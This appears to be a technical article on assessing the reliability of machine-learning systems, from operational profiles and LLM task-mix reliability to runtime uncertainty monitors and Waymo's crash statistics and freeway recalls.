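Images have far too many dimensions for this version of the method. A black-and-white photograph of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers. Even if the assessor divided each pixel's brightness into only "dark" and "light", there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, and almost none would contain an image.

Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the profile in a compressed space. They train a second network to summarise each image in a few numbers (8 or 16 in their tests) and to reconstruct the image from them, then apply kernel density estimation to the summaries. They also use a random sample of images instead of covering every cell. They test the model on slightly altered versions of each sampled image and average the results, giving more weight to images that are more common according to the estimated profile.

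They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model.

| Data set | Training | Error on test images | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
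| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the two measures favor different models. The adversarially trained model makes nearly twice as many errors on the original photographs, but its estimated pmi is less than a third of the other model's. This is because the pmi includes altered versions of each photograph, in which any pixel may change by up to about a tenth of its brightness range, with all such changes equally likely. The adversarially trained model is the safer choice if the camera in use produces noise like that, but the ordinary model is safer if the images are as clean as the test photographs. The choice therefore depends on the image noise in the operational profile, which Dong and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

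They also applied the method to robots. In a simulated inspection mission, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi. On a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, the same training lowered the model's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80 and also reduced its estimated reliability.

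The best check of the calculation comes from CORONET, a medical tool that uses 11 measurements to predict the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. Dong and colleagues' estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 simple random samples. This supports the arithmetic in a case with few dimensions, but it cannot show that the assumed profile matches the patients a hospital will admit.

### How the mix of tasks changes a language model's reliability

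A language model has no single task, so its operational profile has to include how often users ask for each kind of work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, propose a method for this, HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that the model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. For a single task, reliability is one minus the probability of failure on the next task.

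They tested four models on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly on BoolQ, where the answer about a short passage is yes or no. It answered only 55.2 percent correctly on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. If 80 percent of a user's tasks resemble BoolQ and 20 percent resemble RACE-H, the model's reliability for that user is:

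0.8 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.552 = 0.84

For a user with the opposite mix, reliability is 0.2 × 0.909 + 0.8 × 0.552 = 0.62. The first user has a 17 percent chance of getting ten correct answers in a row, and the second has a chance of just under 1 percent, although both use the same model. The mix matters much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 and 84 percent on the two sets. Its reliability on a single task falls only from 89 to 85 percent.

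The figures for GPT-4o illustrate the arithmetic, which holds for any model with two such scores, but they are less useful for judging GPT-4o itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list its RACE-H score as 55.2 percent, the lowest of the four models, but rank it second when they discuss the resulting reliability curves.

HIP-LLM also models uncertainty. It combines information across kinds of task that draw on similar skills, such as two sorts of programming, so many results on one help to estimate reliability on the other. It represents the assessors' opinions before testing as a range, because experts rarely agree on a single figure. For example, if a model passes 9 of 10 tasks and the prior opinions range from the equivalent of one success and three failures to three successes and one failure, the estimated success rate lies between 71 and 86 percent. After 900 passes in 1,000 tasks,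 the same opinions give 89.7 to 89.9 percent, so the disagreement has almost no effect.

More data do not correct a wrong profile in the same way, though a simulation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not show this clearly. They set the true reliability at 58.6 percent and gave HIP-LLM either the true mix of tasks or a mix based on data-set sizes. With large samples, its central estimates were off by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points with the true mix and by less than 0.1 with the other. The two mixes evidently led to such similar answers that chance and approximation affected the errors more than the choice of mix did.

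The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on 257 programming problems rose from 47.1 to 49.4 percent when it was allowed three attempts at each problem and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. That rule suits a programmer who can run the tests and pick the working version, but not someone who has to act on the first answer.

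### What a claim about a language model has to specify

Zhao, a co-author of both methods, argues that an LLM needs the same reasoning as other software, but that every step is harder. His example is a customer-support model that reads billing records and policy documents and answers questions, but cannot change an account. He proposes that the operator accept a particular version of the service only if, for a described population of customers, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure is below 2.5 percent per billing dispute. At 1,000 disputes a day, this hypothetical threshold would allow up to 25 severe failures a day on average, a far higher rate than engineers expect of most safety functions.

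The unit here is a whole conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends when the model answers, the model transfers the customer to a human, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a message limit. Someone has to decide in advance which of these endings count as failures, because the measured reliability of a model that transfers every difficult case depends heavily on whether a transfer is a failure.

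Customers can also express the same dispute in many ways. Suppose 90 percent write a full sentence about a double charge and the model answers correctly, while 10 percent write only "charged 2x??" and the model gives wrong advice. A test that uses only the full sentence finds no failures, but the true failure probability for this dispute is 10 percent. Zhao therefore adds a second layer to the profile for how often users choose each wording or format within one kind of demand. Software that generates paraphrases cannot supply these frequencies, because it does not show what real customers type. If the test cases are a random sample of real messages, they already include this variation, and the assessor must not count it again.

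Failures also differ in severity. In the billing example, using a clumsy phrase is a minor failure, while giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account data or falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved is a severe one. The reliability claim covers only severe failures, much as PFH covers only dangerous ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure occurred. Human reviewers disagree, and LLMs that serve as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers similar to their own. Suppose 1.8 percent of conversations contain a severe failure, and the judge detects 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the good conversations. The measured failure rate will be 0.018 × 0.9 + 0.982 × 0.01 = 2.6 percent, and the service will seem to break the limit. A judge that misses half of the severe failures and raises no false alarms would give a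 rate of 0.9 percent. Zhao suggests that experts audit a sample of conversations to estimate the judge's error rates, which the assessor can correct for. Agreement between several judges is not enough, since they may share a bias.

Even with perfect judges, a low failure count may not be enough to justify accepting a service. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated probability of severe failure is 1.8 percent, but the upper bound is 2.9 percent, so the operator should not accept the service. Twelve severe failures in about 670 independent conversations would produce those figures. With 27 severe failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8 percent, but the upper bound would be just below 2.5 percent and the service would pass.

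That calculation assumes the conversations are independent. If the 1,500 disputes came from 300 customers with five each, and each customer's disputes tended to fail together, the effective sample size might be only 750. The bound would then be about 2.8 percent, and the service would fail again with the same number of errors. Dependence is even stronger within a conversation, because an early mistake stays in the text the model reads before each later reply. HIP-LLM avoids the problem by starting every task in a fresh session. This makes it unsuitable for assistants that remember earlier conversations and for AI agents that carry out long sequences of actions.

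The claim also expires when the service changes, because Zhao ties it to one version. Zhao records the versions of the scoring rules and the judge separately. Without those separate records, an operator who switches to a more lenient judge could mistake the lower failure count for an improvement in the service.

### When the profile is uncertain or changes

The main objection to stating reliability for a described use is that nobody knows the operational profile. Guerriero and colleagues point out that imitating the expected use gives a sound estimate only while the imitation is accurate, and that a change in use after release is more likely to cause unexpected failures in a neural network than in traditional software. Developers also tend to collect equal amounts of training data for each class, whatever the real proportions. CIFAR-10 contains exactly 6,000 images of each class, so a profile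 estimated from it would give frogs and cars the same frequency. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that the task weights in HIP-LLM's main experiments simply follow the sizes of the benchmarks.

For a safety function with a low target, an error in the profile can change the estimated failure probability by a large factor. In the earlier robot example, the model misses everyone who crouches behind a pallet. If the factory knows only that between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of approaches involve someone crouching there, the failure probability could be anywhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, a factor of 100. The failure probabilities for the two GPT-4o users, 16 and 38 percent, differ by a factor of only 2.3.

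One reply is to replace the single profile with a set of plausible ones and claim only what holds for all of them. If an operator of GPT-4o knows that between 20 and 40 percent of tasks will resemble RACE-H, the model's reliability lies between 77 and 84 percent, ignoring the uncertainty in the two scores. The operator can then claim a reliability of at least 75 percent, but not at least 80 percent. Reliability falls below 75 percent once such tasks exceed about 45 percent of the total, so the operator can write that share into the claim as a trigger for reassessment.

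Such a trigger is practical because it depends on inputs rather than failures, so an operator can continuously count how often each kind of task arrives, with little effort and without checking whether the answers were right. Dong and colleagues likewise suggest updating the estimated profile from incoming data, with a detector for sudden changes. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) describes a system that tracks a network's accuracy in operation using rules about the application, and requires a new sample of human-checked results only when necessary.

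These replies work when known demands become more or less frequent. But if nobody has thought of people crouching behind pallets, no profile in the set will include them, and a count of known categories will not reveal them. Zhao accepts that weighting cannot replace observations from a region that the tests left out, and that the evidence may then not support the claim. He also excludes deliberate attacks, because an attacker seeks out inputs that make the model fail, however rare they are among ordinary users.

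Even a correct profile gives only an average failure rate. An operator deciding on a foggy morning whether to run the crane at the clearer harbour needs the failure rate in fog, which is more than 1,600 times the yearly average.

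## The view that the estimate should follow the current conditions

A crane operator cannot judge the risk of a foggy morning from a yearly average, so supporters of situation-dependent estimates want a separate figure for each kind of situation. They would update these figures during operation so that a system can behave more cautiously whenever the current figure is poor.

### Counting successes and failures by situation

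*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method for keeping such estimates. Engineers first list the conditions that affect the model, such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night). Each combination of values is a situation, so these three conditions give eight situations. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation but may differ greatly between situations.

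The evidence comes from tests and operation. A developer can run the model in shadow mode, in which it receives real inputs but does not control the machine, and compare its outputs with the right answers. For each situation, the method counts successes, r, and failures, s, and derives an uncertainty from them:

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Without any observations u is 1, and it falls toward 0 as they accumulate. The estimated probability of success is:

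E = r/(r + s + 2) + a × u

Here a is the success probability assumed before any data arrive, for example 0.5. The formulas come from subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. One success and one failure give an E of 0.5 and a u of 0.5, while 1,000 of each give the same E but a u of 0.001.

It may be unclear which situation an observation belongs to. If the model fails when the sensors indicate an 80 percent probability of rain, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

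Finally, the method averages the estimates into one overall figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. This is the same averaging as for the crane, except that the result also includes the uncertainty in each estimate and in the weights.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 trials. However, the simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test the step that splits observations.

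### The test on driving images

Herd and colleagues then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector they had trained on driving images. They tested it on 10,000 other images from the same collection, which annotators had labelled with the weather and time of day. They measured recall, the share of people in the images that the detector found.

| Situation | People present | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty u |
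|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall is almost the same as the recall in clear daylight, even though the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. With only 22 people, the true recall in such fog could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 44 percent. Even 44 percent is well below the recall in clear daylight, so the weakness is probably real, unless the 22 people came from only a few images. Many of the missed people may have been far away or partly hidden, so a miss in one image is not necessarily dangerous.

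Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers improve the model where recall is low and the uncertainty is small, and collect more data where recall seems adequate but the uncertainty is large. They put the fog case in the second group, although a recall of 0.25 is hardly adequate. Their advice to keep the system out of such fog, or to test it there first, still makes sense.

When they combined all the situations, the overall recall was again 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. By the formula for u, the combined figure is based on the equivalent of about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. This makes a 95 percent range less than five times as wide, increasing it from about 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points on either side.

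The case for the wider range is less clear. If future driving had the same mix of situations and the observations were independent, ordinary statistics would justify the narrow range. Herd and colleagues call the pooled figure overconfident, but they did not use new driving data to check how often either range contains the true recall. The separate figures for each situation are more convincing.

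### Wrongly recognised and rare situations

A rare situation has so few observations that a small sorting error can add enough wrong ones to outnumber them. Suppose 1 percent of the clear-daytime observations are counted as fog at dawn or dusk, either because the labels are wrong or because the sensors always leave a 1 percent probability of such fog. The fog count then gains about 28 successes and 15 failures. Its estimated recall rises from 0.25 to 0.51 and u falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the detector seems both better and more thoroughly tested in fog than it is.

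Herd and colleagues ran a similar test, moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations. They concluded that assigning evidence to the wrong situation mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence. That conclusion is too optimistic for a rare situation next to a very common one.

Some situations have almost no data. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates a recall of 0.33 with a u of 0.67, and the 0.33 comes entirely from the starting assumption of 0.5. The high u is a useful warning, but a system that used only the recall estimate would be relying on a guess.

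Splitting the conditions more finely makes this worse. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, choose conditions for an automated parking system by tracing hazards back to their causes. They divide these conditions into measurable bands, such as five for fog, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities updated as measurements arrive, then estimates an expected performance and a variance from the current light, rain and fog. The bands for light, headlights, rain, fog, snow and speed allow 1,350 combinations. If Herd and colleagues' 24,650 people were spread evenly over these, each combination would have about 18.

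Defining situations more broadly gives each one more data but can hide a dangerous subgroup, such as people in dark clothing at night. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method never gives old observations less weight, so its figures may lag when a model's performance is getting worse. The method also can't include situations that nobody thought to list.

### Comparing live inputs with the training data

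SafeML measures how far the live inputs differ from the training data and treats a large difference as a sign that the model may be less accurate. It requires neither a list of situations nor correct answers during operation. *Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that a detected shift prompts a person to intervene and that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the technique.

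The comparison uses cumulative distributions. Suppose 20 percent of the pixels in the training images are darker than a certain level, but 60 percent of those in today's images are. The gap at that level is 0.4. One of SafeML's measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap at any level. Another, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that SafeML does not set a distance at which the model becomes unreliable, and proposes ways to choose one.

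Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected SafeML to a Bayesian network. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follows a human-driven leader at short distances. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs. SafeML compares the colours of each image with those of training images for the sign the network reports. It flags the image if a statistical test finds a clear difference in any of the three colour channels.

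The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. It then assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle should switch to a simpler form of cruise control. For a vehicle travelling below the speed limit that the network had read, the results were:

| | No flag | Flag |
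|---|---|---|
| Probability of "fully safe" | 42.47% | 2.42% |
| Probability of "critical ML failure" | 4.07% | 54.08% |

A flag therefore makes the fallback state the most likely one even when speed and distance look normal. Without SafeML, the system could misread a sign and still rate "fully safe" as the most likely state.

But the 54.08 percent is not the probability that the network misread the sign. Six flagged images in the test produced this same figure, and the network had read one of them correctly. The Bayesian network received only a yes or no from SafeML, so it could not distinguish a slightly unusual image from a completely unfamiliar one. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report false alarms and occasional missed errors, but the ten SafeML cases in their table are too few to estimate how often either happens.

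### A small shift and a high error rate

A low distance also does not prove a low error rate. Randomly rearranging an image's pixels would not change the distribution of each colour, and therefore would not change the image's distance from the training data, but nobody could recognise the sign. A person in a grey coat against a grey wall may barely change the colour distribution and still be invisible to the model.

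The opposite mistake, raising alarms about harmless changes, is also common. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors that make this mistake by ignoring how much a shift affects performance. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it discards. They found that ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not identify the best one for catching errors.

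One remedy is to reproduce the shift on labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes in the population and for faults in the data supply, since the two can look alike but require different repairs. For a camera, an engineer might darken labelled images to match tonight's light and count the model's errors on them. The method works only to the extent that the engineer can imitate the change.

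Other methods estimate the error rate directly, without knowing the correct answers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the share of each label in the training data as a fixed reference, and its estimates did not become clearly worse as the shares in the detector's output drifted from that reference. Such estimates always depend on an assumption about what stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's deterioration with certainty from unlabelled data alone.

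### An error estimate for each output

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which attaches an error estimate to every output and leaves the model unchanged. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, uses information about each input, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, to sort inputs into groups with similar error rates. Developers count the model's errors in each group on separate data and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. In use, each output receives the bound for its group. The wrapper also checks whether the model is outside its intended area, for example by satellite position.

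Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested uncertainty wrappers on images of German traffic signs. Their model misclassified 7.89 percent of single images. When they combined its outputs for successive images of the same sign by voting, the error rate averaged 5.57 percent over ten images and was 3.69 percent at the tenth. A wrapper that also used the agreement among earlier outputs bounded the error probability at 0.72 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence, in 65.9 percent of cases. In about two thirds of cases, the vehicle could therefore use a bound less than a seventh of the average error rate.

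Even 0.72 percent is high for a safety function. At ten signs an hour, it allows about one misreading every 14 hours, though few of these would be dangerous. The stated confidence is also questionable. The researchers based the bounds on 392 filmed approaches to signs, each rendered in 28 versions with different weather and dirt. Errors on images of the same sign tend to occur together, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of images.

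Groß and colleagues also tried simpler ways to combine the estimates for successive images. Multiplying them as if the errors were independent made the result highly overconfident. Choosing the lowest estimate was better but still increased overconfidence, because the lowest of several estimates is often too low.

The yes-or-no questions that wrappers use can also make their estimates jump. If a group ends at a certain amount of rain, slightly more rain can change the estimate abruptly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) tries to reduce this problem with softer transitions. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared wrappers with conformal prediction, the method that Thumm and colleagues used to size the spheres around a person's joints. Wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for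 single outputs, while a combination of both methods worked best for sets of possible answers. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to planned international guidance, the specification ISO/IEC TS 25223.

A model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the corners of a runway in a camera image and estimate the precision of each location. They warn that in unfamiliar conditions such a network may be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so they added a check borrowed from satellite navigation. Four corners give eight coordinates, but an aircraft's position and orientation take only six numbers, leaving two to test whether the corners fit the known shape of the runway. The check can reject a misplaced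 corner, but it would accept four wrong corners that fit the same runway seen from somewhere else.

### Acting on the estimate

An estimate of low reliability protects people only if the machine responds to it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, list possible responses: slowing down, handing control to a human driver, switching to a simpler proven algorithm, and carrying out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. An operator can also restrict use in advance, for example by keeping vehicles out of fog. A handover works only if the driver is ready to take over, and slowing down helps only if the warning comes early enough.

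A good estimate can also let a machine do more. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated the gap between two vehicles in a platoon. The follower must be able to stop in time if the leader brakes, and the leader can brake harder on a road with more grip. Underestimating grip is therefore dangerous because it makes the gap too short.

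| How the follower allows for the leader's grip | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Always assumes the highest possible grip | 14.67 m |
| Uses a learned estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.73 m |
| Uses an estimate and uncertainty for the current situation | 12.65 m |
| Uses the full range of likely values for the current situation | 10.64 m |
| Also accepts more uncertainty when a driver is supervising | 10.36 m |

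The best version shortened the gap by 29 percent with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, but by only 13 percent with a human-like 0.8 seconds. The simulation allowed an estimate to be dangerously low at most once in 100,000 or a million cases, and it calculated those rare cases by assuming that errors in measuring grip follow a bell curve. If real errors are extreme more often than the curve predicts, the shorter gaps are less safe than calculated.

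### A changing estimate and a fixed target

The buyer of a safety function sets a target failure rate before the equipment enters service. An estimate that varies from 10⁻⁸ per hour at noon to 10⁻⁴ at dusk does not show whether the equipment meets a limit of 10⁻⁷. To determine that, the designer has to set a rule for responding to the estimate and calculate the failure rate that results from following it.

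The foggy harbour has fog 5 percent of the time, and the crane's average rate there is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose a visibility sensor stops the crane in fog. The rate per operating hour stays below 10⁻⁷ if the sensor misses no more than 1.7 percent of the foggy hours, or about seven and a half hours a year. The designer can test the sensor against that requirement in advance. The crane would then be idle for about 430 hours a year.

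Kläs and colleagues do a similar calculation for a camera that looks for stop signs on German streets. Their target is to keep the share of cases where it misses a sign without giving a warning below 0.2 percent. They then add the other factors one at a time, and each changes the miss rate they can accept in testing.

| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable miss rate in testing |
|---|---|
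| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| Use outside the intended streets in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% |
| A detector that catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A position check that catches about half of the use outside those streets | 0.25% |

They assume that the camera always misses the sign outside the intended streets, because nobody has tested it there. In the example, the detector caught 85 of about 200 misses, but they count only 30 percent as caught, the share that this result supports at 99.99 percent confidence. The calculation therefore uses a fixed share measured beforehand, not the runtime check's changing readings. That share counts only if the vehicle responds safely to the warning.

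They would not count a detector like SafeML at all, because measuring the share of errors it catches would require a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, and no such sample exists. They still recommend using one as a last line of defence.

Dividing operation into situations can also weaken a target. In road vehicles, the required integrity level depends partly on how often a hazardous situation occurs. If analysts split "driving in fog" into forty narrow cases, each case looks rare and may receive a lower level, even though the vehicle spends the same time in fog. Groß, Adler and their co-authors quote a clause of ISO 26262 that forbids this "inappropriate lowering" of the level.

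A machine that proceeds only when its risk estimate is low creates another bias, the same one that arises from choosing the lowest of several estimates. It accepts a disproportionate number of outputs whose risk is underestimated. Developers therefore need to measure the failure rate among accepted outputs directly rather than infer it from the average estimate.

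## The view that the whole system should be judged by harm in the field

Every approach so far depends on recognising the model's errors, which is hard when a missed person walks past unharmed. Collisions are much easier to recognise, so another option is to count the harm that a complete system is involved in per mile, hour or trip, and compare it with the harm from people or conventional equipment doing the same work. The learned component then needs no failure rate of its own.

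For a driverless car, the whole system includes the sensors, the learned models, the conventional software around them, the brakes and the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. If two parts fail from a shared cause, or if a monitor catches most of a model's errors, the crash count already reflects the effect.

The usual criterion is a positive risk balance, which means less harm overall than the baseline. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links it to recommendations that a German ethics commission made in 2017. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk before there are crashes to count:

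risk = Σ (how often a scenario occurs) × (probability of a crash in it) × (severity of that crash)

This resembles the earlier formula for p, with severity added. In the field, analysts can skip the sum and count the crashes.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless taxis provide most of the evidence. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

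| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 1,024 injury crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in about 183, including those that were another driver's fault.

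These figures are not PFH values, because PFH includes dangerous failures that hurt nobody and excludes crashes the equipment did not cause. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, the human benchmark converts to roughly 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes per hour, well above the upper limit of SIL 1. If society accepts human driving at that rate, comparing a system with human drivers may be a more useful test than applying an absolute limit taken from machinery.

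### How the human benchmark was built

Waymo took the figures for human drivers from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where its own cars had driven too few miles for a comparison.

Waymo has to report even slight contacts, while human drivers often report nothing, so a count of all crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. The comparison therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. About 32 percent of human injury crashes also go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

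Place matters even more, because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have a rate of 0.67, which is 90 percent below the local benchmark but only 66 percent below the one for Phoenix. Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way because the human mileage data are annual averages.

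An analyst comparing human drivers with a driverless fleet can also go wrong by counting crashes per mile instead of crashed vehicles per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's records correspond to the rate for crashed vehicles. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

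The average human driver is also a lenient standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions unimpaired drivers as an alternative baseline. Waymo models an attentive, unimpaired driver in some of its other research, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they travel.

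### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

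The results varied by city. Waymo's police-reportable crashes were 76 percent less frequent than those of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent less frequent in San Francisco, but 4 percent more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, and IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

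Part of the reduction in injuries may come from empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the car was empty in about half of driverless crashes. In a sample of more serious driverless crashes, 28 percent caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44 percent when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

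If Waymo's injury rate rose by the same proportion as the increase from 28 to 44, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would be 72 percent. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would leave a reduction of 59 percent. This test is deliberately harsh, since many human crashes do go unreported. On the point about empty cars, Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent.

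Newer human-driven cars are a tougher comparison than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used both. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than for the latest ones, so better vehicles explain little of the difference. (The reinsurer Swiss Re led this study in collaboration with Waymo.)

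The method can also give an unfavourable result. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that, in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise had a significantly higher rate than the same drivers. A good safety record for one company's cars is therefore weak evidence that another company's cars are safe.

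### The freeway closures

The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 cases of its cars driving into roadworks the following spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

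The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes two of the events that led to the ban. Three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

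On November 11, California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. At the end of November, its only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways.

None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have added to Waymo's crash count even if it had included freeways. The city-street average was not useful for judging them either, because it contained no freeway driving. But cars had repeatedly entered places where people work on foot, and a regulator who looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act until someone was hit.

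### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, provides for warnings of this kind. It centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement that shows whether a claim in that argument still holds.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) adds that an SPI needs a threshold tied to a particular claim. Smooth cornering makes passengers more comfortable, but a measure of it is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. SPIs can be lagging indicators, such as collisions, or leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor misses, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

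UL 4600 therefore does not rely on outcomes alone. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the standard requires a developer who claims that a car's perception is good enough to support the claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Judging the whole system was supposed to make such component error rates unnecessary.

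As an example with invented figures, suppose a safety case claims that cars enter closed freeway lanes at most once per million freeway miles. If the fleet drives 500,000 freeway miles a week, it should average at most two entries every four weeks. Chance will sometimes produce more, so the operator sets the alarm at six in four weeks.

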